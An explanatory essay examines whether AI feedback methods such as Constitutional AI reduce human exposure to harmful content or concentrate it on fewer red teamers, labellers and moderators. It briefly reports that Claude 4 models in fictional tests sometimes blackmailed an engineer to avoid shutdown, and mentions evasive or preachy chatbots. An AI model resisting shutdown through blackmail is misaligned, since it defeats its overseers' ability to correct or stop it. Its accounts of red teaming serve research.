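# Does AI feedback remove human exposure to harmful content, or concentrate it on fewer people?

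## How people came to read harmful content, and what AI feedback replaced

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text from huge numbers of internet pages. Those pages include hate speech, descriptions of abuse and advice on committing crimes, and a model with no further training will often produce the same kind of material. Developers therefore train the model further to avoid harm, which requires someone or something to judge which answers are harmful. At first, companies paid people to provoke disturbing answers, read them and label them. With AI feedback, a model does the labelling by following written principles. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the best-known version, *Constitutional AI*, in December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) hoped that it would spare people some unpleasant work.

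It is not obvious whether AI feedback removes human exposure to harmful content, because labelling is only one part of the job. A developer can automate the labelling and still need people to get a model to produce harmful answers, check how well the labelling model does, and decide the cases it cannot. Total human exposure might then fall a long way, while the few people who remain each read more of the material than anyone did before.

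### Training a chatbot on human labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's labels to train a model to produce the answers they prefer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied it to harmlessness at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, eight months before the Constitutional AI paper.

Crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks through online platforms, were asked to red team the model, which means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. A worker might ask for help with planning a bank robbery or try to coax out toxic language in a chat. At each turn the model returned two answers, and the worker continued the conversation from the more harmful one. Each choice gave the researchers a harmlessness label, a judgement of which of two answers is less harmful.

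The researchers then trained a second model, the preference model, on the picks. It takes in an answer and the conversation before it and returns a single score, which is higher for answers that workers would find less harmful. If one answer scores Δ higher than another, the predicted probability that a person would prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is 50% for equal scores and about 88% for a difference of 2. In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

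Nobody needs to read anything during that last step. RLHF had already automated most of the judging, so people read answers only to label them and to test the result. Still, Bai and colleagues collected about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, which means that workers read at least 88,000 answers, though by no means all of them were disturbing. Asking workers to pick the worse answer each time also made a conversation more harmful as it went on. The researchers did this so that workers could fully exploit a model's weaknesses, but later advised others to do the opposite, because the data taught the model a lot about bad behaviour and little about good. They warned workers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task, where people asked for ordinary assistance and picked the better answer.

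*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the attack work in more detail. Each paid task consisted of five conversations, and workers were instructed to take four turns in each. With two answers per turn, a full-length task produced 40 answers, and workers could finish at least two tasks an hour. Many conversations were shorter, and workers rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful.

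In a second round of reading, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 finished attacks, rate how far the attack had succeeded and tag the type of harm. Because the reviewers had no part in writing these conversations, the researchers let them preview the text and skip it. The reviewers' ratings agreed only weakly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Weak agreement is a reason to have several people read the same transcript, which increases the total amount of harmful content people read.

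### Handing the label to a model

Constitutional AI starts from a chatbot that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful. Such a model tends to comply with harmful requests. The paper illustrates the method with a mild example, a user's request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.

The helpful model agrees to help break into someone's wifi and recommends an app, which it has made up. The researchers' software then adds a standing instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The model writes a critique saying that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Another instruction asks for a rewrite without the harm, and the model produces a revision that advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk. The software joins the revision to the original question, as if it had been the model's first answer. It runs the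 critique and rewrite four times for each prompt, each time guided by one of 16 written principles drawn at random. The researchers then train a fresh model to imitate the revised answers.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Bai and colleagues learned this by reading samples, including the harmful first drafts.

The next stage follows RLHF, except that a model rather than a person judges which answer is less harmful. The newly trained model writes two answers to each attack prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one principle, set out as a multiple-choice question. One principle is to choose the answer that is less harmful and that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. In the wifi case, the feedback model should favour an answer that explains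 the problem over one that names an app. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label. A label of 0.8 to 0.2 can therefore express doubt, whereas the earlier RLHF work treated every human choice as all or nothing. The researchers mix these labels with human labels for helpfulness and train a preference model on both. The rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

Set side by side, the two procedures use people at these points:

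| Step | RLHF for harmlessness | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attack prompts | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' earlier prompts, plus new ones from a model |
| Critiquing and rewriting harmful answers | No such step | A model |
| Harmlessness labels | Crowdworkers | A model with written principles |
| Helpfulness labels | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |
| Scoring answers during reinforcement learning | Preference model | Preference model |
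| Comparing the finished chatbots | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |

The steps that people still did differ a lot in how much disturbing material they involve. Helpfulness labeling involves little, since workers mostly bring ordinary tasks. The human-written attack prompts came from earlier red-teaming experiments, so reusing them required no new reading or writing. In the final comparisons, however, crowdworkers tested harmlessness by again trying to provoke the models and choosing between two answers at every turn, which is nearly the same job that the feedback model had just taken over. Some of the models had no harmlessness training. The scale was smaller, but a developer who wants to know how people judge a new chatbot has to run such a test each time.

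Near the end of the paper, Bai and colleagues express the hope of sparing people, writing that developers may no longer need "an army of human red teamers". Red teamers write attacks, but the method mainly replaces human labels. The two tasks are easy to confuse because under RLHF one person did both in the same sitting. Model-written prompts did take over part of the attack writing, but that is a separate piece of automation that could succeed or fail on its own. Some of the reading that the method saves was also a safety check, and in the same passage Bai and colleagues worry that with less need for human feedback, developers could more easily release systems that people have not properly tested and observed.

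Anthropic has since extended the method but still uses human feedback. In its January 2026 announcement of a new constitution for Claude, Anthropic said that Claude now uses the document to generate many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Yet the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, still lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work for people on outside platforms. Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an August 2026 article in The Next Web on the company's risk report. That work included red teaming. The figures do not separate disturbing exchanges from ordinary ones, so they don't show how much harmful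 content people read.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an article in TIME magazine, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya, starting in November 2021. Around three dozen workers were split into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They read passages, some of them graphic descriptions of child abuse, torture or suicide, and labelled them by category, rather than writing attacks or comparing answers. OpenAI used the labels to train a classifier, a model that marks content as allowed or not allowed, and later built it into ChatGPT as a filter.

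Sama and its workers disagree about how much each person read. Three workers said they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said 70, or about one every eight minutes. Passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Nobody could read 250 long ones carefully in a shift, so the top figure implies that most passages were short or that workers skimmed a lot. After-tax pay was $1.32 to $2 an hour according to Perrigo, and $1.46 to $3.74 according to Sama. All four workers Perrigo interviewed described being mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. The interviews show that text can cause such effects without images, though four are too few to establish how common the effects were among three dozen people.

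Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, and accounts of why differ. Sama pointed to a separate image-collection pilot, in which OpenAI's instructions had come to include illegal categories. OpenAI called the collection of child abuse images a miscommunication. Four employees said that managers had blamed TIME's earlier investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. When managers told the labellers that Sama wanted to stop exposing them to explicit content, one worker recalled answering that they supported their families with this job. Sama moved most of the labellers to lower-paid projects, where they no longer got a monthly bonus of about $70 for working with such content, and others lost their jobs.

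Constitutional AI as Anthropic published it would not have replaced these workers, because their labels were used for a filter, not to choose between a chatbot's answers. The underlying idea does apply to their work, though. Bai and colleagues also found that language models could spot harmful conversations and sort them by type of harm, which is close to what the teams in Kenya did by hand.

### Exposure, dose, density and concentration

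Exposure here means reading, viewing, hearing or writing disturbing material as part of one's work. Writing counts because a red teamer has to imagine the harm before any model responds. Dose is how much exposure one person gets, measured in hours or disturbing items per day or week. Density is the share of what a person reviews that is disturbing. Concentration means that fewer people bear the same or less total exposure, and each person's dose or density rises.

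Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each read 100 items a day, 20 of them disturbing. Total exposure is 200 disturbing items a day, with a dose of 20 per reviewer and a density of 20%. The company then adds a model that handles the easy cases and passes on 100 items a day, 80 of them disturbing. It keeps two reviewers, who read 50 items each. Total exposure falls from 200 to 80, and eight people no longer see any disturbing items. The remaining two read half as many items as before, but their dose doubles to 40 and the density rises to 80%. If the company had kept all ten reviewers and split the work evenly, the density would still have risen to 80%, but the dose would have fallen to eight. The dose therefore depends on staffing as well as on how good the model is.

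Exposure to harmful content was already uneven before AI feedback. Of the 324 crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 wrote about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Those 50 averaged more than 600 attacks each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Nobody assigned the work this way; most workers were paid by the task and could take on as many more tasks as they liked. A fair test of AI feedback has to compare it with this uneven split rather than assume that everyone did an equal share.

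With AI feedback in place, people still meet the material in three kinds of work:

- Writing attacks. Red teamers go on looking for weaknesses that automated attacks miss.
- Checking machines. Someone has to read a sample of what a classifier has marked in order to learn how often it is wrong. The same goes for an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answers in training or testing.
- Deciding escalated cases. Escalation means passing a case to a human reviewer because the machine cannot decide it, or because a rule does not allow it to.

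## The case that AI feedback lowers human exposure

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for developing Constitutional AI. They wanted to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, to build chatbots that explain their objections instead of dodging the question, to train with rules that anyone can read, and to change a chatbot's training without collecting new human labels each time. They also hoped to do without an "army" of red teamers, which would spare people "rather unsavory work", but this was not one of the four reasons. They did not measure how much disturbing text anyone read, before or after.

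Anthropic soon gave the benefit more weight. In an April 2023 policy memo, the company listed three reasons why the method of Bai and colleagues mattered, and wrote under the third that the method "does not require exposing human crowdworkers to potentially offensive model outputs." *Claude's Constitution*, a post Anthropic published the same year, listed exposure to disturbing outputs first among the shortcomings of human feedback, ahead of cost and speed. The company wrote that it could now train out harmful behaviour "without needing lots of humans to view large amounts of disturbing, traumatic content".

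The memo's wording is too strong if it covers the whole method. Crowdworkers still tested the finished chatbots, and in the same memo Anthropic warned that the method was no substitute for thorough testing before release. The post's wording is easier to defend because it allows for a few people still reading some of the material.

### OpenAI's argument about content moderators

In *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), OpenAI made a similar case for the moderators who check what people post on online platforms. It proposed that GPT-4, then its leading model, should apply a platform's written rules. A policy expert writes a rule and labels a small set of examples. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the expert's answers. Where they disagree, the expert asks GPT-4 for its reasoning and clarifies the rule if its wording caused the disagreement. They repeat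 this until the expert is satisfied. The platform can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier for everyday use.

OpenAI said this would cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours and "relieve the mental burden of a large number of human moderators". The proposal is closer than Constitutional AI to the Kenyan labellers' job because it also involves sorting text into categories. In principle, an expert's small set of examples could replace most of the tens of thousands of passages those workers read.

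OpenAI inferred that automating the work would help moderators because constant exposure causes stress, but it gave no figures for how much less anyone would read. It also expected people to keep monitoring the results and to spend more of their time on "complex edge cases". There was good reason to keep people involved in 2023, when GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators in OpenAI's internal test but worse than experienced ones, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023).

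Accuracy is now a weaker objection, at least by the companies' own figures. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its newest moderation systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the commentator Charles Arthur, who wrote that when people moderate, they end up traumatised and the public disapproves, but when AI does it, "traumatising nobody", the public complains about lost jobs and accountability instead. He is right about any post that a machine handles from start to finish, but "nobody" is an exaggeration because Meta still employs reviewers.

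### Who did what in the 2022 experiments

The Constitutional AI paper is unusually useful here because Bai and colleagues published counts for nearly every step that could involve harmful content.

| Harmlessness work | People | Models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack prompts used to make training labels | 42,496 (from earlier work) | 140,335 |
| Further attack prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 491,142 |
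| Comparisons used as training labels | 0 | 182,831 |
| Comparisons used to test 24 versions of the chatbots | 8,135 | 0 |

The researchers got the model-written prompts by showing a language model a few examples and having it write more. Models wrote about 94% of all the attack prompts in the table. They also wrote four revised answers for each of the 182,831 prompts in the first two training stages, more than 730,000 in total, and people read only samples of these.

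The model-written attacks do not depend on AI feedback, since the researchers also used the 491,142 extra attacks to train baseline chatbots with ordinary RLHF. AI feedback itself replaced human judgment only in the 182,831 comparisons.

The 8,135 comparisons that workers made in the tests give a rough idea of how much human work was left. They equal 4.4% of the number that the feedback model made, or about one for every 22, and 19% of the number of human-written attack prompts. Bai and colleagues do not report either ratio, and neither is a share of the total effort, because the units differ. An attack prompt is the first part of a conversation and may run to several turns, while a comparison is a choice between two answers at a single turn. Workers in the tests also wrote the human side of the conversation, so each comparison required them to compose a message and read two answers, whereas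 the feedback model only had to choose.

Counting comparisons also gives a worker's choice between two polite refusals the same weight as a choice between two detailed accounts of violence. If most of the harmful material came up in tests of the versions without harmlessness training, a small share of the comparisons could account for most of the exposure.

Bai and colleagues did some of the testing without human readers. They trained a model on crowdworkers' earlier ratings to predict how harmful a conversation was, on a scale from 0 to 4. They then had each of several chatbot versions answer 64 attack prompts 256 times. Each version gave 16,384 answers, slightly more than the 16,270 that workers read in all the harmlessness tests. But they cautioned that the model's scores might be poorly calibrated, since workers interpreted the scale in their own ways, and they based their main results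 on the human tests.

### Why the first model saved little

Bai and colleagues do not estimate how many comparisons AI feedback spared people, but the history of their data suggests that the number was close to zero for this first generation. The figure of 182,831 comparisons does not measure that saving.

Workers under RLHF labelled answers as they wrote their attacks. Anthropic later reused those attacks as prompts for Constitutional AI, and used the old labels to train the RLHF chatbots in its comparison. People had already read the answers by then, so having a model make new labels did not reduce anyone's exposure.

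It is harder to say how much exposure AI feedback prevented for the 140,335 model-written prompts. Nobody had labelled answers to those, and doing it by hand would have meant reading more than 280,000 answers. But much of this labelling happened only because a model could do it cheaply. Anthropic's earlier RLHF work had managed with about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and there is little reason to think the company would have paid people for another 140,000.

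AI feedback reduces human exposure when a developer needs labels again. Anthropic, for example, had trouble with evasive chatbots. In earlier work, its researchers had asked workers to judge answers only by how harmful they were. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is harmless, so the chatbots probably learned from the labels to dodge questions. By the time of the Constitutional AI paper, the researchers wanted chatbots to engage and explain. They told the workers who ran the new tests to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, but the RLHF chatbots still learned from labels made under the old instructions.

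Some of the chatbots trained with AI feedback became preachy and began adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies to most attacks. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. Somebody had to read enough replies to notice the problem, but fixing it did not require new human labels. At the earlier scale, another round of labeling would have meant people provoking the chatbots and reading 88,000 more answers.

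Developers also need new labels because a chatbot changes as it trains. Its answers become less like the ones the preference model learned to score, so the scores become less reliable. Anthropic had found it valuable to keep collecting human labels on the newest version's answers. Bai and colleagues pointed out that AI feedback could automate this labeling completely.

Suppose a developer relabels five times at the earlier RLHF scale. With human labels, people read 440,000 answers. With AI feedback, they read none for labelling and about 680 per version for testing (8,135 comparisons across 24 versions is about 340 per version, with two answers in each), so the difference grows with each round.

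This example assumes that the developer would have paid for all five rounds. Some would have kept using outdated labels instead, and for them the reduction in exposure is smaller. Cheap labels also encourage people to train more models. Bai and colleagues looked forward to generating labels for dozens of traits and studying how they interact. Every new version that a developer tests with people adds some reading, though it would take about 130 versions at 680 answers each to match one round of human labelling. On the paper's figures, AI feedback should greatly lower exposure from labelling for any developer who updates its models regularly.

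### How safety training has changed since 2022

Developers have since handed more of the work to models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method for training the company's o-series models, which reason at length before answering. OpenAI starts with a model that has had no safety training. It adds the relevant part of its written safety policy to a request, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. OpenAI then removes the policy text and trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided. A second model with access to the policy scores the answers to filter the training examples and guide reinforcement learning.

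Nobody has to label an answer in this procedure. Constitutional AI had already automated the choice between two answers, and here models also write the reasoning that the chatbot learns from. OpenAI said it wanted to stop relying heavily on human-labelled data, and did not mention the welfare of labellers. The requests must still be sorted by safety category beforehand. If people do the sorting, it is a smaller version of the labelling that the Kenyan teams did.

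OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists three earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as sources of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generates. It says that specialised models may also produce examples for safety and evaluation, and that OpenAI and its vendors still create data for a wide variety of tasks. It gives no amounts for either kind of data, so it cannot show that people now make less of the safety data.

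Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the company trained Claude 4, its training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness still consisted mostly of ordinary RLHF chats. This training was not enough for models that act on their own. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, each with a tempting but unethical way to reach a goal. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI judge found that the model had resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%.

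A much smaller set of conversations worked as well as the test-like scenarios, with about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) compared with 85 million. In each conversation, a user asks for advice on an ethical problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. Claude drafts the user's message, improves it, writes an answer and then rewrites the answer to fit the constitution. When the researchers left out the final rewrite, the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19%.

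This adds an argument for lower exposure that nobody made in 2022. If a model can learn good conduct from a discussion of copyright, developers may need less harmful text, and most of what a person checking the data reads will be mundane. So far, however, the evidence covers blackmail and sabotage by AI agents, not hate speech or descriptions of abuse. Kutasov and colleagues also kept the training on harmful requests and attempts to get around safeguards, and they present their methods as an addition to it.

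*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to change a chatbot without relabelling. Before the usual fine-tuning, the researchers trained models on generated documents that discuss the rules the model should follow. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the rules in those documents. So a developer could revise the rules and generate new documents without changing the labelled examples.

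Models now produce harmful examples for classifiers as well. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on harmful text and language models, says such datasets reduce reliance on ethically sensitive real-world material. One of them contains 25,861 stereotypes in 20 languages. Collecting that many from real posts would expose people to a lot of abuse, including abuse aimed at real victims. Generated stereotypes are still unpleasant to read, so the size of the benefit depends on how many of them people have to check.

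None of this has removed people from safety training. Anthropic's notice about how it trains its models says that human reviewers evaluate several responses to a prompt for safety, quality, helpfulness and accuracy. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also lists both human annotation and synthetic data among the company's data sources. A growing company can automate most of its labelling and still employ more human labellers than before. AI feedback lowers exposure compared with doing the same labelling by hand, but that doesn't show that total exposure across the industry has fallen since 2022. No developer has published the figures that would settle whether it has.

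### The risk of fewer people reading

Bai and colleagues italicize the word "observed" in their warning about poorly tested systems. A worker who labels answers also sees how the chatbot behaves, and may notice a fault that nobody thought to put in the instructions. If a model does the labelling, nobody has that chance unless the developer pays someone to read the answers.

The amount of text has since grown far beyond what a small team could read. The 10,000 transcripts in the first experiment by Kutasov and colleagues contain about 30 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 1,500 hours to read them, and the researchers tried many such datasets. They also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training, which did even worse than the AI judge. They suspect it was poor at recognizing good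 conduct in situations so unlike ordinary chats. They compared the two by training on the transcripts each selected and testing the results, which works only for faults that somebody has already built a test for.

Bai and colleagues wanted to keep human supervision, and their stated goal was to make it "more efficient, transparent, and targeted". For harmful content, targeting means sending people the answers that a model is unsure about or that could do the most damage. A developer would learn more from 100 of these answers than from 100 chosen at random, but far more of the targeted answers would be disturbing.

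## The case that exposure is concentrated, moved or changed in kind

Sending people only the answers that a machine finds difficult is an efficient use of their time. Critics of automation worry that those answers will also be the worst ones to read. Their objections contain three separate claims:

- Exposure is concentrated. Machines take the easy cases and a small staff gets the rest.
- Exposure has moved. Contractors, volunteers or ordinary users now meet the material, and nobody counts them.
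- Exposure has changed in kind. People spend less of their time judging harmful text and more of it inventing harmful text.

People often treat these claims as one. In a single sentence, *The People Behind the Screens*, a report by the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, describes moderators who train AI systems, review the systems' errors and "must identify the most disturbing content". But someone could spend all day training a system or reviewing its errors and read mostly harmless posts.

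Evidence that exposure has moved can count against the claim that it has been concentrated. If a company replaced ten full-time reviewers with 2,000 occasional volunteers, exposure would move to the volunteers, but each volunteer would see much less harmful content than the reviewers did.

### Why automation leaves work for people

The idea that automation leaves people with the hard part is older than AI feedback. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot automate. The operator may end up with an "arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support.

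Operators of an automated plant mainly watch the system and take over when it fails. Someone who rarely controls the plant loses the skill and no longer keeps track of what the plant is doing, but has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Automating the easy parts of a job can therefore make the difficult parts harder. Even a motivated person also cannot keep looking for a rare fault for more than about half an hour.

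In content work, a reviewer who sees only escalated cases might similarly lose touch with ordinary posts and judge less well. Bainbridge did not discuss disturbing material, so her argument doesn't establish that escalated cases are more upsetting. She called the job of monitoring an automated system "very boring but very responsible". Someone who checks random samples of an accurate classifier's decisions may have that kind of job, in which little of the content is harmful.

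Gray and Suri (2019) spent five years studying people in the United States and India who do paid online tasks behind services that look automatic. Their book, *Ghost Work*, describes a "paradox of automation's last mile", in which "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans". When engineers automate a task, cases come up that they did not foresee. They pay people to handle those cases, and the answers help to train the system until it can handle them itself. By then someone has thought of a new use for AI, which brings its own unforeseen cases, so new temporary tasks keep replacing the old ones.

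Only some of the tasks in the book involve anything unpleasant. Joan, in Houston, labels sexual pictures that users of social media and dating sites have flagged as offensive, and makes about $40 in a ten-hour day. Kala, in Bangalore, asks her teenage sons about a sentence containing the words "chick flick", and together they decide that it has no adult content. A worker in Hyderabad compares two photos of an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard.

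Gray and Suri's argument also doesn't establish how the new tasks compare in size with the old ones. People still had to test the chatbots in the Constitutional AI experiments, but they made far fewer comparisons than the feedback model did. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the stronger claim that the more AI aims to automate human tasks, the more it depends on data from humans. This was already untrue of harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) makes the opposite mistake when it states that Constitutional AI has no annotators, since crowdworkers still labelled answers for helpfulness.

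Gray has applied the paradox to content moderation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. She argued during the Covid-19 pandemic that AI could not do such irregular, interpretive work well enough without people. Her argument is a weaker reason to expect human work today. Meta reports in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that its newer systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

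Bainbridge gave two other reasons why people remain in automated systems: automating some tasks costs more than it is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems without a person involved. People may therefore keep reading harmful content even where a model could judge it better.

### A smaller staff with the hard cases

UNI Global Union argues most directly that AI concentrates exposure. It says AI "transforms" moderation jobs instead of eliminating them, leaving workers with the more complex cases that AI cannot process. The union surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 workers in six countries. It campaigns for limits on moderators' exposure, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is also well placed to hear from people whose employers discourage them from talking.

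One moderator told the union about a team leader who gave all the sexually explicit content to a single worker because that worker seemed best at it. The worker had no rotation or break from the material. This is a clear case of concentration, but the team leader caused it and could have done so without AI.

Meta describes a similar change as an improvement. Its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them mild or clearly within the rules. As of 2024, Meta's software ranked posts for review by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of breaking the rules. Ranking by severity and by likely violation should raise the density of harmful content in what reviewers see. Meta has no obvious reason to exaggerate this change, so its account is better evidence than the union's general statement, but the company gives no figures for density or dose.

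Automation can also lower the density of disturbing posts in human review, because many of the worst posts are easy to judge. There is little doubt about which rule a beheading video breaks, but whether a joke contains a slur can depend on who is speaking and where. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) defines hard cases as those with complex values, cultural context or ambiguous intent, which have little to do with how disturbing a post is. Meta also plans to give AI more of the "repetitive reviews of graphic content", as quoted in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter on misinformation. If that works, reviewers will still judge posts that depend on context but will see less graphic content.

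Meta reserves some decisions for people, including final appeals by users whose accounts it has disabled and reports to law enforcement. Many of the appeals may involve nothing graphic, but the reports could involve some of the worst material on the platform.

Reviewers who find their work harder may not be seeing worse content. Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators for *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (The Star, 2025), and 12 said their AI tools made the job harder. They complained about wrong suggestions, such as a tool that pointed to a car's fuel gauge when the problem was its speed. This is closer to a finding Bainbridge cites, in which operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to their work.

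The average dose also depends on how many reviewers remain. Meta planned to replace more than 90% of its content review employees with AI for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to eMarketer's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI*, which relays a Financial Times report. Suppose 10% of the reviewers stay. If 20% of the disturbing material still reaches people, the average dose doubles, and if 5% does, it halves. Evidence that the dose has risen must therefore show that staff numbers fell faster than total exposure. Showing a rise in density requires comparing the share of disturbing items before and after, and a count of "complex" cases can't replace that comparison.

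### People whom nobody counts

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that automation can spare moderators some horrific content, but adds that the people hired to train the AI "face a similar dynamic". *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) likewise points to contract and gig workers who repeatedly see disturbing output while training the moderation systems inside generative AI. The University of Washington's *Who Sees the Dark for AI?* (2026) warns more broadly that when users see a clean interface, the danger may only have moved to a worker they never hear about.

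*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, by four Microsoft researchers (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), gives the fullest account of who these people might be and treats red teaming as a form of labour. Some red teamers are employees with secure jobs, though they may be unable to refuse a request or speak publicly about it. Companies also bring in outside experts, whom they may compensate with software credits or prestige, and increasingly pass work to vendors, often overseas. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and the organisers opened the event to novices, including children. Ordinary users also contribute when they click "thumbs down" on a bad answer, usually without learning what happens to their feedback.

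This shows that many people outside the companies see harmful output, but not that the exposure moved to them from someone else. Outsourced labellers and crowdworkers already did much of this work before AI feedback, so most of the labels that a model now makes would otherwise have come from outsiders. The DEF CON volunteers probably added to staff testing and replaced little of it.

Some moderation work may even be moving in-house. Meta has said it will rely less on outside vendors for moderation, and it plans to strengthen its own specialist team. TikTok may be doing the opposite, since RMIT reports that the company planned to cut 300 jobs in Dublin and might outsource more. A claim that exposure has moved needs evidence that the same kind of work has shifted from one group to another.

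The complaint about counting is harder to dismiss, because a company that counts only its employees could report a fall in exposure after moving the work to people it doesn't employ. Official statistics don't help much, since even the total number of online gig workers is uncertain. Gray and Suri collected estimates for the United States that use different definitions and range from about 1.25 million people to 20 million. These include drivers and many others who never see harmful content.

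### From judging harm to inventing it

Gillespie and colleagues first describe what red teaming and content moderation have in common. Both involve nearly the same categories of harmful content, including graphic violence, hate speech, self-harm and child abuse. In both cases, companies reacted to complaints from users and the press, relied on their own employees at first, and then turned to cheaper outside labour. Social media companies kept the work secret and were slow to support moderators, and Gillespie and colleagues want AI developers not to repeat this.

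A moderator reads posts that other people wrote, whereas a red teamer may have to help create the harmful material. This can mean taking on the role of a trafficker or a racist, inventing a plan that such a person might use, and then judging the model's answer. Some red teamers first study real hate groups to make the role convincing. Others play vulnerable people, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. Gillespie and colleagues say this takes an "antagonistic imagination", and a red teamer who is good at it gets more harmful answers to read.

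Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red teamers' role-play "interactional labor" and treat it as a hazard separate from reading harmful content. They argue that it can cause moral injury, meaning lasting guilt or shame from doing, or failing to prevent, what one believes to be wrong. They also compare red teamers with undercover police, who sometimes lose their sense of self after breaking rules for a good cause.

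Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay, not a study, and they acknowledge that there is "little empirical research" on how red teaming affects people psychologically. They cite one study in which red teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar difficulties. That finding is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that inventing harmful content is worse than reading it.

Later research has filled only part of the gap. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies people who build red-teaming datasets, but its conclusions are mainly about how they understand risk and what they overlook. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on how to expand red teaming while protecting the people who do it.

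Crowdworkers under RLHF already wrote attacks as well as judging the answers, so AI feedback did not introduce the work of inventing attacks. If a worker spends half an hour on each task and a model takes over the judging, writing becomes the whole job instead of half of it, but the worker writes no more than before. Models can also take over the writing, as they mostly did in the Constitutional AI experiments. The job does change, however, for a labeller who moves to a red team.

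This change would leave people worse off overall only if an hour of inventing harmful content did so much more damage than an hour of reading it that total harm rose despite the hours of reading saved. Nobody has measured how the damage per hour compares.

### The questions the evidence has to answer

- **How many people?** The count has to cover employees, contractors, outside experts and volunteers, both before and after the automation.
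- **What dose?** An average can hide the one worker who gets all the explicit content, so the evidence should include the heaviest doses.
- **What density?** This requires someone to record how much of the material is disturbing, separately from how hard it is to judge.
- **Doing what?** Hours spent writing attacks, checking machines and deciding escalated cases may carry different risks.
- **With what protection?** University of Washington proposes that developers document whether workers received warnings, could refuse or rotate, and still had care after their contracts ended.

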